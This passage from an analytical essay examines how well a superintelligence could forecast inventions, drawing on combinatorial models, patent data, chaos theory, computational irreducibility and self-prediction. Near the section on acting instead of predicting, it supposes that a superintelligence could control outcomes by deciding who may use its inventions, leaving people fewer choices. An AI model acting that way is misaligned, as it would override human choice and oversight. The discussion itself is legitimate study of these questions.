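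Mathematics can also handle uses better than Kauffman and Roli suggest. In *Towards a logic of affordances*, Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues (2025) treat a possible use as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, each with certain properties. For example, whether someone can dunk a basketball depends on the player's height and agility, on the ball, and on whether the playground has a hoop. With nine players, one ball and ten playgrounds, there are 90 cases to check, and the possible dunks form an ordinary set.

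Kauffman could reply that in real life the lists of actors, objects and environments keep growing. His second reason is persuasive here. In 1265 nobody could have foreseen the electrical use of a screwdriver, because nobody had the concept of a circuit. The uses a forecaster cannot list are therefore the ones that depend on concepts or things it lacks, as with the alpha-particle counter.

It is also possible to assign a probability to something without knowing what it is. Loreto, Servedio and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics on expanding spaces*, trace this idea back to the nineteenth-century logician Augustus de Morgan. A simple version, which Fred Hoppe published in 1984, uses an urn that starts with one black ball of weight $\theta$. Drawing the black ball adds a ball of an entirely new colour. Drawing a coloured ball adds another of the same colour, and each coloured ball has weight 1.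 After $t$ draws, the chance that the next draw will bring a new colour is

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + t}$$

If $\theta$ is 10, the chance of drawing a new colour is 10 percent after 90 draws. Calculating this doesn't require a list of the colours that have not appeared yet. A forecaster could similarly set aside some probability for "an invention of a kind I have not thought of", and adjust it according to how often such surprises have occurred.

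Kauffman and Roli acknowledge that predictions of new uses could be informed guesses. Answering the objection that a vast enough intellect could calculate the whole future, they say they are "clearly referring to human impossibility", which leaves open how much a superintelligence could do. In *A third transition in science?*, they add that they do not expect anyone to find a formal proof of their claim, since a proof would need the mathematics that they say does not apply. They still conclude there that general artificial intelligence is impossible, but this does not follow, because a machine can find many new uses for things without being able to list all of them.

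Kauffman's collaborators seem to disagree about whether the possibilities exist before anyone finds them. *Explaining Technology*, a 2023 book by Kauffman, the economist Roger Koppl and others, says that the potential combinations at any moment "exist independently of the entrepreneur" who discovers them. If they do, the possible next inventions form a definite set, and the only obstacle to forecasting them is the size of that set.

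### A flat start and a sudden rise

Kauffman and his colleagues have also written an equation for how many things there will be. This is awkward, because Kauffman and Roli say that no equations can apply to the emergence of new uses. The equation does not try to describe the things, however, only to count them. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, named after the theory of the adjacent possible, give it as

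$$m_{\text{next}} = m - \mu m + \sum_{k=2}^{m} s_k \binom{m}{k}$$

Here $m$ is the number of different things that exist at one step, $m_{\text{next}}$ is the number at the next step, and $\mu$ is the fraction that becomes obsolete and disappears between the two. $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the existing things, and $s_k$ is the share of those choices that produce something new. That share can be smaller for larger groups, since it is harder to make many things work together.

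If every combination works and nothing disappears, two things become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. Lower success rates delay this explosion but do not prevent it. With a success rate of 1 percent, the number stays small for a long time, then explodes after 85 steps. At one in ten thousand, it takes 7,800 steps. The explosion is sudden because each new thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so each addition takes at most half as long as the one before.

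Small changes in the inputs can greatly change when the explosion happens, or prevent it. In the version with the 1 percent success rate, everything eventually dies out if more than 0.5 percent of things disappear at each step. At 0.4999 percent, the explosion still happens, but not until step 686. A forecaster who slightly overestimated the rate of obsolescence could therefore predict extinction when an explosion was coming.

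Another version of the equation is harder to forecast from past trends. Existing things mostly improve one at a time, which makes the total grow by 1 percent per step, and only one combination in a million works. Growth is almost perfectly exponential for about 210 steps, then explodes with what Cortês and colleagues call "essentially no warning". Extending the curve would not have predicted the explosion. Someone who knew both rates could have calculated its date quite accurately, but in practice the success rate of combinations that nobody has tried would be difficult to know.

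It is unclear how well the equation describes history. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018), Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues fitted a version of it to world output from AD 1 to 2015. They allowed combinations of up to four goods and started with either 50 or 88 kinds of goods. Their curve stays nearly flat for centuries and then rises sharply. They concluded that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere, and that it happened in England largely by accident.

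The economist Arthur Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, calls this curve-fitting. He says the equation's success rates are fixed numbers chosen to give the right shape, whereas real success rates depend on laws, funding and the persistence of particular inventors. Evidence about where inventions happened supports him. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, assembled a data set of innovations throughout history and found them far more geographically concentrated than population. For much of history, a single continent or a few countries produced over half of them. If only random tinkering mattered, we would expect inventions to be spread more evenly.

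The long flat start depends partly on what one measures. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, economic historian Brad DeLong argues that technology improved steadily before 1800, but that population growth absorbed the gains, so average income hardly changed. A forecaster in 1700 who tracked techniques might have seen more of what was coming than one who tracked wages.

Forecasts of when such curves will explode have a poor record. Koppl and colleagues recall that in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors extrapolated the world's accelerating population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact date was a joke, but the estimate seems to have been sincere. Population growth began to slow around 1970, when people in richer societies started having fewer children, a change no one could have predicted from the earlier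 curve.

### Searching without listing

Inventors do not normally go through every combination. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials for his light-bulb filament, but he already had most of the rest of the lamp and knew what the one missing part had to do. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that in his own work the "sterile combinations do not even present themselves" to the inventor's mind.

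A designer can rule out useless combinations without examining each one, because excluding a component halves the number of combinations left. Suppose someone wants to build a battery from a stock of 400 components, which form about 10¹²⁰ combinations. If they can see that 380 of the components are irrelevant, the remaining 20 form only 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A physical law can rule out even more at once. For example, conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, whatever its parts.

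Proteins show that such a search can succeed even when most possibilities are never tried. A protein of 200 amino acids, with 20 kinds to choose from at each position, can have any of about 10²⁶⁰ sequences. Kauffman and Roli point out that the universe could never make them all. Yet living things contain many working proteins of about this length, which evolution found largely by altering ones that already worked.

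Dismissing possibilities in groups is only as reliable as the reason for doing it. Rutherford in effect dismissed all the ways of getting energy from atoms for a reason that did not apply to neutrons. Conservation of energy is a much safer reason, because it applies even to parts that nobody has thought of yet. To rule out a whole class of inventions, a superintelligence would need reasons like conservation of energy.

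Finding an invention is also different from foreseeing it. If a system uses good judgement to find the one battery that works among a million candidates, that judgement is part of the inventing, and the system doesn't know the result until the search is over. Before it starts, it knows which regions it will not search and what it hopes to find in the rest. That is enough to forecast whether some inventions are feasible, but not to specify their designs.

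### What patents show

Patents give the best available measure of how much invention is recombination. The US patent office labels what is new in each patent with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. One code, for example, covers the use of certain superconductors for measuring and testing. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) found in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* that 77 percent of US patents from 1790 to 2010 had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 percent by the end of the period.

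They also counted how often a patent combined a set of codes that no earlier patent had combined. About 60 percent of patents did, and that rate stayed roughly the same for almost two centuries. The other 40 percent reused an existing combination, usually to refine it. Entirely new codes appeared much less often after about 1870, and most inventions since then have combined existing kinds of technology.

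The patents also support the view that inventors search selectively. Youn and colleagues estimate that if inventors had picked combinations at random, the chance of picking the same one twice would have been about one in ten thousand, rather than 40 percent. A few codes and combinations appear often, while most are rare. About 44 percent of patents with several codes have all of them in a single broad class of technology. Even for recombinant DNA, a clear breakthrough, 20 of the patent's 24 codes came from one class. The possible combinations vastly outnumber those inventors have used, and Youn and colleagues suggest that many of the rest, such as "espresso-making toothbrushes", would be pointless.

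A forecaster in 1950 could reasonably have expected that about six in ten future patents would contain new combinations, that many would stay within one field, and that most would be built from familiar kinds of technology.

But the codes make the past look more orderly than it was. Whenever the patent office creates a code, it also applies it to older patents that fit, so an 1880 patent may carry a code that nobody had thought of in 1880. A forecaster at the time would not have had concepts for all the building blocks that look familiar in hindsight. The slow arrival of new codes therefore does not show that inventors were using building blocks that anyone could have listed at the time.

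### Can novelty be regular?

The steady 60 percent rate suggests that the amount of novelty may be predictable even when its content is not. Tria and colleagues built a simple model with this property by extending Hoppe's urn so that one new thing leads to others.

The urn starts with balls that are all different colours. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and writes down its colour. They put the ball back with $\rho$ more of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, they also add $\nu + 1$ balls of colours not already in the urn. Those new colours stand for the possibilities a new idea opens up.

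Let $D$ be the number of different colours drawn after $t$ steps. Each first-time draw uses up one untried colour and adds $\nu + 1$, so the urn gains $\nu$ untried colours overall. After many steps, the chance of drawing a new colour is the number of untried balls divided by the total number of balls:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx \frac{\nu D}{(\nu+1)D + \rho t}$$

If $\rho$ is larger than $\nu$, repeats take over and $D$ becomes small compared with $t$. The first term in the denominator then hardly matters, and the equation becomes $dD/dt \approx (\nu/\rho)\,D/t$, whose solution is a power of $t$. Loreto and colleagues derive all three cases:

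$$D(t) \sim \begin{cases} t^{\,\nu/\rho} & \text{if } \nu < \rho \\ t/\log t & \text{if } \nu = \rho \\ t & \text{if } \nu > \rho \end{cases}$$

For example, if $\nu$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 4, then $D$ grows like the square root of $t$, so four times as many draws bring twice as many colours. This is true even though the urn keeps acquiring colours nobody could have named at the start. Unlike the TAP equation, the urn never explodes, because each draw can produce at most one novelty. The number of possibilities keeps growing, but the number that become real depends on how many draws someone makes, much as the number of ideas Weitzman's inventors can develop depends on their budget.

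Real data show similar patterns. Tria and colleagues studied words in texts, songs played online, edits to Wikipedia pages, and user-added tags on websites. In each case, the number of different items grew as a power of the total. The exponent was 0.45 for a large collection of books, so a text ten times as long had about 2.8 times as many different words. It was 0.78 for tags on a bookmarking site, so a collection of tags ten times as large had about six times as many different tags. Related new items also clustered together more than they did when the researchers shuffled the data. Someone who discovers one song by a musician often goes on to play others, so the latest novelty is some evidence of what the next will be.

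None of the four data sets contains inventions, though, and the novelties they do contain are modest. A song that is new to one listener, for example, usually already exists. Tria and colleagues only speculate that technology follows the same law. The model also treats all novelties alike, while a forecaster worried about weapons cares much more about some inventions than others. Even if the forecaster knew that a system would make about a thousand inventions next year, they would not know whether one of them was a new pathogen.

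Jones offers a different reason why progress might be steady. Suppose the quality of each combination is a random draw from a bell curve. The best of $N$ draws is then about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the average, which grows extremely slowly with $N$. Going from 100 components to 400 multiplies the number of combinations by about 10⁹⁰ but only doubles the quality of the best one, from about 12 standard deviations to about 24. If the number of components grows at a steady percentage rate, so does the quality of the best combination, because the rarity of very good combinations roughly offsets the huge number of possibilities. This assumes that inventors can find the best combination without testing all of them, which may become harder as the possibilities multiply. Still, the number of combinations can explode without technology improving explosively.

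### Which forecasts suffer

The growing number of possible ideas hurts design forecasts most, and they get harder with each step ahead. In the example with 100 ideas, a capable system might examine all 4,950 pairs and pick out the promising ones. But to describe the fourth round of inventions, it would have to know the results of the first three, and by then it would have done most of the inventing.

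Someone who can name an invention's function can still forecast whether it is feasible. Nobody needs to survey all possible devices to judge whether a battery with twice today's capacity is possible. But the argument does rule out a complete list of such forecasts. A system might correctly say that it could build a better battery, a faster chip and a new antibiotic, and still omit the invention that turned out to matter. For the same reason, it could not promise that none of its future inventions would be dangerous merely because it had thought of no dangerous ones. It would need a reason that also covers the inventions it has not thought of.

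Timing forecasts are more reliable for totals and averages than for particular inventions. Patenting rates, growth in the number of new things and trends in technology costs can be fairly regular even when the individual inventions behind them are surprising. The main danger to these forecasts is a change in the underlying process, such as the sudden takeoff in the TAP equation or the slowdown that made von Foerster's estimate wrong.

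The growing number of possible ideas makes an invention's effects much harder to forecast, even when the forecaster has the design. An inkjet printer works by placing tiny drops of material very precisely, and Youn and colleagues note that this ability has found uses unrelated to printing documents. Those uses arose when other people combined it with their own work. A forecaster can usually predict an invention's direct effects, but its indirect effects depend on combinations that do not exist yet.

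A superintelligence would add to the difficulty by inventing quickly. Suppose people would take forty years to complete the first four rounds of the example, and a superintelligence completes them in one year. By the end of that year, the number of untried pairs has risen from 4,950 to 127,540, about 26 times as many. If the system's forecasting sped up as much as its inventing, it could still predict about one round ahead. But each round would last three months instead of ten years, so anyone relying on its warnings would have much less time to act on them.

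## Why is prediction not only a matter of intelligence?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence for which "nothing would be uncertain". It would know every force in nature and the state of every object at one instant, and it could work out what would follow. Only this last ability is much like intelligence. People learn what forces exist through experiments and where things are through measurement, and even a perfect reasoner needs computing time to work out the consequences. A superintelligence that had narrowed its next invention down to five candidates might still be unable to tell which would work, because it lacked a measurement, an experimental result or the time to finish the calculation.

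### The prediction horizon

No measurement is exact, and in some systems, called chaotic, small errors grow very fast. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz built the best-known example from three equations in 1963. The equations contain no randomness, so anyone who knew the starting state exactly could calculate the whole future, but a small error in the starting state would soon make the forecast badly wrong.

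A short calculation gives the time before a forecast fails. Let $\delta$ be the error in the first measurement and $\Delta$ the largest error the forecast's user can tolerate. In a chaotic system a small error grows roughly exponentially, so after a time $t$ it has become $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. The growth rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and it depends on the system. The forecast stops being useful at the time $T$ when the error reaches $\Delta$:

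$$\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$$

Dividing by $\delta$, taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the prediction horizon:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2 / 2$, or about 0.35 per day. If new instruments make the initial measurement a thousand times more precise, the horizon extends by $\ln(1000)/0.35$, or about 20 days, because a thousandfold increase is roughly ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. To forecast a full year ahead, the initial error would have to be about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the largest tolerable error.

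Reasoning ability does not appear in the formula. A more intelligent forecaster might build better instruments or find a use for a rougher forecast, but it could not change how fast the errors grow. Mistakes in its theory and rounding in its arithmetic also act as starting errors, so even perfect instruments would not eliminate them all.

The weather may be even less predictable than the formula suggests. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz noted that errors in the position of large storm systems double about every three days, but that errors in the clouds inside them double faster. Each finer level of measurement therefore extends the forecast by less. If measuring the storms adds three days to a forecast, and each finer level of detail adds half as much as the one before, measurements can never add more than six days in total.

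Other chaotic systems are predictable for much longer. The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is about a millisecond for some electrical circuits, a few days for weather and four to five million years for the inner solar system, according to doc.surf's *Chaos theory*. We can therefore tell little about whether a particular forecast is hopeless just from knowing that the system is chaotic.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

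AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated whether chaos limits what any intelligence can do. As an example, Heninger (2023) analyzed a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks.

Imagine two balls heading for a disk of radius $R$ on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart. They hit the curved surface at slightly different points, so they leave in directions that differ by at least $2d/R$. By the time they have crossed the distance $L$ to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

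$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d$$

When a ball bounces between disks of radius 2 cm placed 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies any error in its predicted position by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to at least 2.4 cm, enough for the ball to miss the next disk. Someone who could locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, and locating it a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine more.

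Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing an object's position and velocity exactly at the same time. Heninger cites it in treating atomic precision as a limit in principle, but for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it allows a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, about ten million times finer than an atom. Because errors grow so quickly, even that precision would only raise the limit on prediction from 12 bounces to about 22.

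In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that performance on some tasks has a low limit that no amount of intelligence can raise. They think this is probably true of predicting some important aspects of human behaviour, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They admit that nobody knows how much this chaos affects the behaviour of a whole brain.

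Critics mostly accept the mathematics but reject what the investigation infers from it. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that a simple version of the argument would also rule out human planning. If chaos is common and planning requires prediction, humans should be unable to plan, yet they clearly can. The important question is how many useful regularities people have not yet found, and chaos theory does not answer it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence impossible, but it does not address the narrower claim that some forecasts can never be very accurate.

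Another objection is that people seldom need the details that chaos destroys. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate record. But that record is itself a useful forecast, which a farmer can rely on when deciding what to plant. *How chaotic is chaos?* describes the same thing in computer calculations, where a program that follows a chaotic system soon ends up on the wrong path but still shows correctly where the paths go overall.

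Heninger and Johnson agree that forecasters can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, but they give two exceptions. In some systems the statistics change unpredictably, and in others the starting point determines which of several very different patterns the system follows. Technology may sometimes resemble the second kind, for example when an early accident determines which of two rival standards everyone adopts.

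Chaos probably matters less for predicting whether an invention will work than for predicting the events around it. A device that failed whenever a part was slightly too wide would be impossible to manufacture, so engineers choose designs in which small errors die out. A forecaster can therefore often judge a finished design without having to predict anything chaotic. It is harder to forecast who will make a discovery, in which month, or what people will do with it, because small accidents can affect all of these.

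### Processes without a shortcut

Exact knowledge of the starting point does not always help. The physicist Stephen Wolfram coined the term "computational irreducibility" for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running them step by step. His main examples were cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule.

In the automaton called rule 110, each cell is either 0 or 1, and all cells change at once. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1. A 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours are 1. Starting from a single 1, the first six rows are:

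```
     1
    11
   111
  1101
 11111
110001
```

The rule is simple, but the pattern soon becomes very complicated. With the right starting row, rule 110 can carry out any calculation a computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore count it as irreducible in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, meaning that to learn what the row looks like after a million steps, one must in general run all million. Some starting rows are easy to predict, such as a row of zeros, which never changes, but no shortcut works for all of them.

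A fast computer could still get ahead of an irreducible process in the outside world. It would have to go through every step, but it might do so a thousand times faster than the process itself. (It could not get ahead of its own thinking in this way, which is a separate problem.)

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether such systems become predictable when the forecaster ignores some detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and searched for a new rule that the coarse cells would follow. If $A$ is the original rule, $B$ the new one and $C$ the step that turns blocks into single cells, then for every starting row $a$ they required

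$$C\left(A^{Nt}a\right) = B^{t}\,C(a)$$

Here $N$ is the number of cells in a block, and the exponents count how many times each rule runs. Running the detailed system and then blurring it must give the same result as blurring first and then running the simpler rule. They found a coarse rule of this kind for 240 of the 256 simplest automata.

Rule 146 is a good example because its detailed pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Any unbroken stretch of 1 blocks therefore loses a block at each end every three steps. A forecaster can calculate that a stretch of 30 blocks will be gone after 45 steps without simulating those steps, though the small-scale pattern around it remains just as hard to predict.

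The evidence for irreducible systems is thinner than the figure of 240 suggests. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 with such a proof, and the only simple coarse rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is trivial. It amounts to the correct but not very useful forecast that the pattern 01010 may be present at the start but will never appear again. They also showed how to build an irreducible automaton with a less trivial coarse description, by running rule 110 and rule 128 side by side and looking only at the second. So irreducibility does not rule out useful coarse forecasts, but the coarse question someone cares about may not have an easy answer.

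How well an invention can be predicted depends largely on how much detail the question requires. Engineers can work out whether a new alloy will be strong enough for a bridge without following each atom. But whether a new drug will harm one patient in ten thousand may depend on details that any coarse description would leave out.

### How far above human experts?

Even if there is a limit to how well anything can predict, a superintelligence could still predict much better than people unless people are already close to that limit. The researcher Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that people probably aren't close to it. Human brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on limited energy, and it would be a coincidence if these constraints had stopped evolution at the point where more intelligence no longer improves prediction.

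Sotala's main evidence is that people already differ greatly in how well they forecast. In a large forecasting tournament on world events, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. The best participants had no secret data, and Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors. If errors about world events grew as they do in a chaotic system, tripling the horizon would have required cubing the ratio of tolerable to initial error. The other forecasters therefore probably did worse because of how they used their information, not because they had reached a hard limit.

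Sotala expects AI systems to improve further by running larger simulations. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. But more variables are not always necessary. Klein describes a professor who used only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to forecast fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms. He went wrong mainly because the government closed unproductive factories more cautiously than it had promised. A system that kept an explicit model could add the government's caution as a fourth factor and do better next time.

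Learning to forecast well requires feedback. Weather forecasters become skilled because they face similar tasks every day and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often face unique cases and may never find out. Forecasting major inventions is more like the analysts' work, because each invention is different and the outcome may not be known for decades. A superintelligence that invented quickly would get feedback sooner, but the inventions it most needed to forecast might be the least like its earlier ones.

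The tournament also covered a limited time range. Sotala notes that the accuracy of forecasts of world events falls towards chance for events three to five years away. The tournament results show that better reasoning can extend the reach of forecasts from 100 days to 300, but they give little reason to expect that it could extend it from five years to fifty. Sotala rules out a single plan that covers every possibility. He expects a superintelligence to act more like a strong game player, who cannot work out a winning strategy before the first move but adapts faster than the opponent.

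### What self-improvement can add

A system whose forecasts were not good enough might try to rewrite itself into a better forecaster. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues that this would achieve less than people expect. The paper responds to Bostrom's argument that a self-improving machine could become superintelligent very quickly.

Benthall models prediction with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing data $D$:

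$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability before seeing the data. $P(D \mid H)$ is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and $P(D)$ is how likely they are overall. An agent could improve its predictions in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
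- It could start with a better prior. Benthall says it cannot do this intelligently, because the prior is by definition whatever the agent believes before it learns anything.
- It could get better data, which has no fixed limit, but the data have to come from outside.

Suppose a system gives a new battery material a 1 percent chance of working. It can run a test that 90 percent of working materials and 5 percent of useless ones pass. If the material passes, its probability of working rises to 15 percent. Passing a second, independent test with the same accuracy raises it to 77 percent. If the system instead spends that time rereading old data that are equally likely whether or not the material works, the probability stays at 1 percent, no matter how fast it reads.

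The argument has weak points. A limit matters only to a system that is near it. Exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for most realistic problems, so real systems use approximations, and better approximations could improve their predictions a great deal. Some questions also need no new data. For instance, the computer search that refuted Euler's conjecture in 1966 required no measurement, because the answer already followed from arithmetic.

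Benthall's treatment of the prior is also too strict. His agent has a probability for every hypothesis from the start, whereas real forecasters often fail to think of the right one. Physicists in 1935 largely overlooked fission, although the chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that uranium hit by neutrons might break into large fragments. A physicist who had thought harder about the existing data could have assigned fission a higher probability without any new experiments.

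Finally, a system that can act in the world can buy computers and collect data. Benthall acknowledges this and says that how hard this is depends on the system's surroundings. He calls his case "not a decisive argument" and suggests that people worried about AI should pay attention to who controls access to data. His case is most persuasive for an isolated system with a fixed set of facts. Such a system could still discover much that those facts imply, but it could not learn which of two equally plausible claims is true.

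### What only an experiment can settle

The nuclear chain reaction depended on a fact that had to be measured. In January 1939, Szilard knew that uranium splits, but not whether each split released enough neutrons to cause at least one more. Heavy nuclei contain a larger share of neutrons than the lighter nuclei they split into, so there was good reason to expect a few left over, but nobody could calculate how many. That spring, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris measured about 3.5 per split, and the accepted figure is now about 2.5. If it had been 0.5, no uranium reactor could ever have run.

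A superintelligence in 1939 with the same data would have had the same problem. It might have thought of fission years earlier and designed a better experiment, but the physics of the time was compatible with more than one answer. When two theories fit all existing observations and differ only on something nobody has measured, a reasoner can prefer the simpler one but cannot be sure it is right. Thought alone can provide only a conditional forecast, such as Landau's 1934 remark about neutrons.

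Computer simulation can replace many experiments when scientists know the relevant laws and the calculation is manageable. Carmakers, for example, simulate crashes before they test real cars. Chemistry is harder to simulate, even though physicists have known the basic equations for about a century. Describing $n$ interacting quantum particles exactly generally takes $2^n$ numbers, even if each particle has only two possible states. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and check the results against experiments to find out where the approximations fail.

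A simulator can also be accurate in most respects and wrong about something important. PreventionWeb's *AI meets its match* describes a study by Selz and Craig on weather models that learn from past data instead of solving physical equations. In those models, tiny errors grew much more slowly than in the real atmosphere. A forecaster who trusted such a model could get good forecasts for tomorrow and still overestimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

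Experiments slow a system down more in some fields than in others. Sotala expects that an AI could master mathematics and software security largely by studying existing material, but that physics would probably need new experiments. The need can also vary within a single project. A commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. Better simulation might reduce the number of drug candidates that reach a trial. But it could not easily show that a drug is safe after five years of use unless researchers already knew of an early sign that reliably predicts later harm.

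So a superintelligence could foresee some kinds of invention much better than others. It might forecast a new algorithm or proof by thought alone, at least once it had nearly found it. A forecast about an untested material or a living organism would depend on the result of an experiment until somebody did it.

### Acting instead of predicting

The strongest reply to all these limits is that an intelligent agent can influence events as well as observe them. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* attributes the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann: "What we cannot predict, we shall control."

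Pinball itself is an example. Heninger concluded that nobody can play consistently well without prediction, but he also described how professionals manage to. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that returns it to them, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, quotes the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball.

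The horizon formula shows why this works. Suppose again that errors double every two days, and that the first error is 1 percent of what the user can tolerate, which gives a horizon of about 13 days. If someone can measure the system and push it back on course every week, the error stays below the tolerable limit, and the system can stay near the chosen path indefinitely. The controller needs to predict only a week ahead, even if the plan lasts for years.

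Commenters on the pinball essay add that speed, good predictions and strong interventions can partly replace one another. In a fusion reactor, simple but very fast control systems hold in place hot plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A pendulum will balance upside down without any prediction if its pivot vibrates quickly enough.

AI Impacts notes that to control a chaotic system, a controller must be able to act on the same things that the disturbances act on, and to do so faster than the Lyapunov time. Nobody can yet do this with the atmosphere. People are also hard to control because they may notice the attempt and resist it.

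An inventor that can steer its own research can make some of its forecasts come true. If a system plans to test battery materials until one succeeds, and can change direction after each failure, it may be able to forecast a better battery within two years without knowing which material it will use. The forecast still depends on a suitable material existing, because steering the research can't change how strongly atoms bind.

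Control could help most with forecasts of an invention's effects, which are otherwise the most exposed to accidents and other people's ideas. One commenter suggests limiting hurricane damage by adjusting taxes and insurance decades in advance so that fewer people build on the coast, which would not require predicting any particular storm. Similarly, a superintelligence could make an invention's effects much easier to forecast accurately by deciding who may use it and for what, since that would leave people with fewer choices.

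## Can a system predict its own future output?

A superintelligence that steers its own research knows what it will work on, but it would also want to know what the work will produce. A program that starts in the same state, with the same inputs and random numbers, gives the same output every time. Unlike a human inventor, a system on ordinary digital hardware could therefore save its current state, run a copy on a practice problem, and learn exactly how it would respond.

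A superintelligence could also read its own code, which sometimes settles questions that test runs cannot. If a program's only print instruction prints either "yes" or "no", a reader knows it will never print "maybe", whatever its input. Reading the code would help less with a system like today's neural networks, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers adjusted during training.

A system can forecast some of its own actions because it knows its plans. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, treats a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. Someone who decides to go for a walk this afternoon usually goes, so that prediction is more reliable than a guess about what a colleague will do. Ismael adds that some of these predictions are weaker than others. A person can be very sure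 of raising a hand one second from now but less sure of exercising all month. Likewise, a system that decides to spend next month working on batteries can be fairly confident that it will, but it can't infer from that decision whether it will find a better battery.

### A complete forecast of oneself

In 1957, Popper mentioned a formal proof meant to show that a predictor cannot foresee its own results. He had published early versions of the argument in 1950, but according to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof he had in mind came out only in 1982, in his book *The Open Universe*. He held that a machine can never finish a complete forecast of itself before the events it describes.

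Suppose a machine tries to print everything it will do in the next hour. The forecast has to include the printing itself, then the printing of that description, and so on. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has a similar problem. After a year of writing his life story, he has covered only his first day, so he falls further behind as he writes.

A rough count supports Popper. Let the machine have $m$ bits of memory and write at most $w$ bits per step. Its full state at each of the next $T$ steps comes to $mT$ bits, and writing them all down takes

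$$\frac{mT}{w} \ge T$$

steps, because no machine can write more than its whole memory in one step. It therefore finishes the forecast no earlier than the last state in it. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory that writes one gigabyte per second needs 16 seconds to record a single state, and it passes through billions of states in that time.

The count is for a machine that writes out every state, but regular behaviour has a much shorter description. A program that counts to a billion and then prints "done" could start by printing the correct prediction "I will count to a billion and then print 'done'".

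Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, report that Popper also argued that a physical predictor cannot contain enough information about itself. As far as code is concerned, this is wrong. Programmers know many programs that print their own complete text, such as this one in the language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

A program can reproduce its own code by storing a template and inserting a copy of the template into its gap. Capturing its own changing state is harder. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor whose detailed model of itself contains another such model, which contains another. It describes the outcome as unclear, because each of these has limited computing power. A sensible designer would use a rougher model at some level, which would make the forecast incomplete.

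Another of Popper's arguments used Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Popper described a question of this kind about whether the machine's own information was consistent, and argued that the machine could not predict whether it would later be able to answer it. Rummens and Cuypers reply that someone could build a machine that answers every mathematical question with an error message, and its answers would be easy to predict. They add that Popper seems to admit that his arguments are not fully convincing.

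The biologist John Maynard Smith was more sympathetic. Reviewing *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, he found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". In that form the claim is probably right but quite weak. A superintelligence choosing between research projects would not need to be certain or to predict its every step.

### A program that does the opposite

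Some forecasts fail no matter how narrow they are. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) begins with forecasts that fail because people hear of them. For example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, takes more care, and proves the agent wrong.

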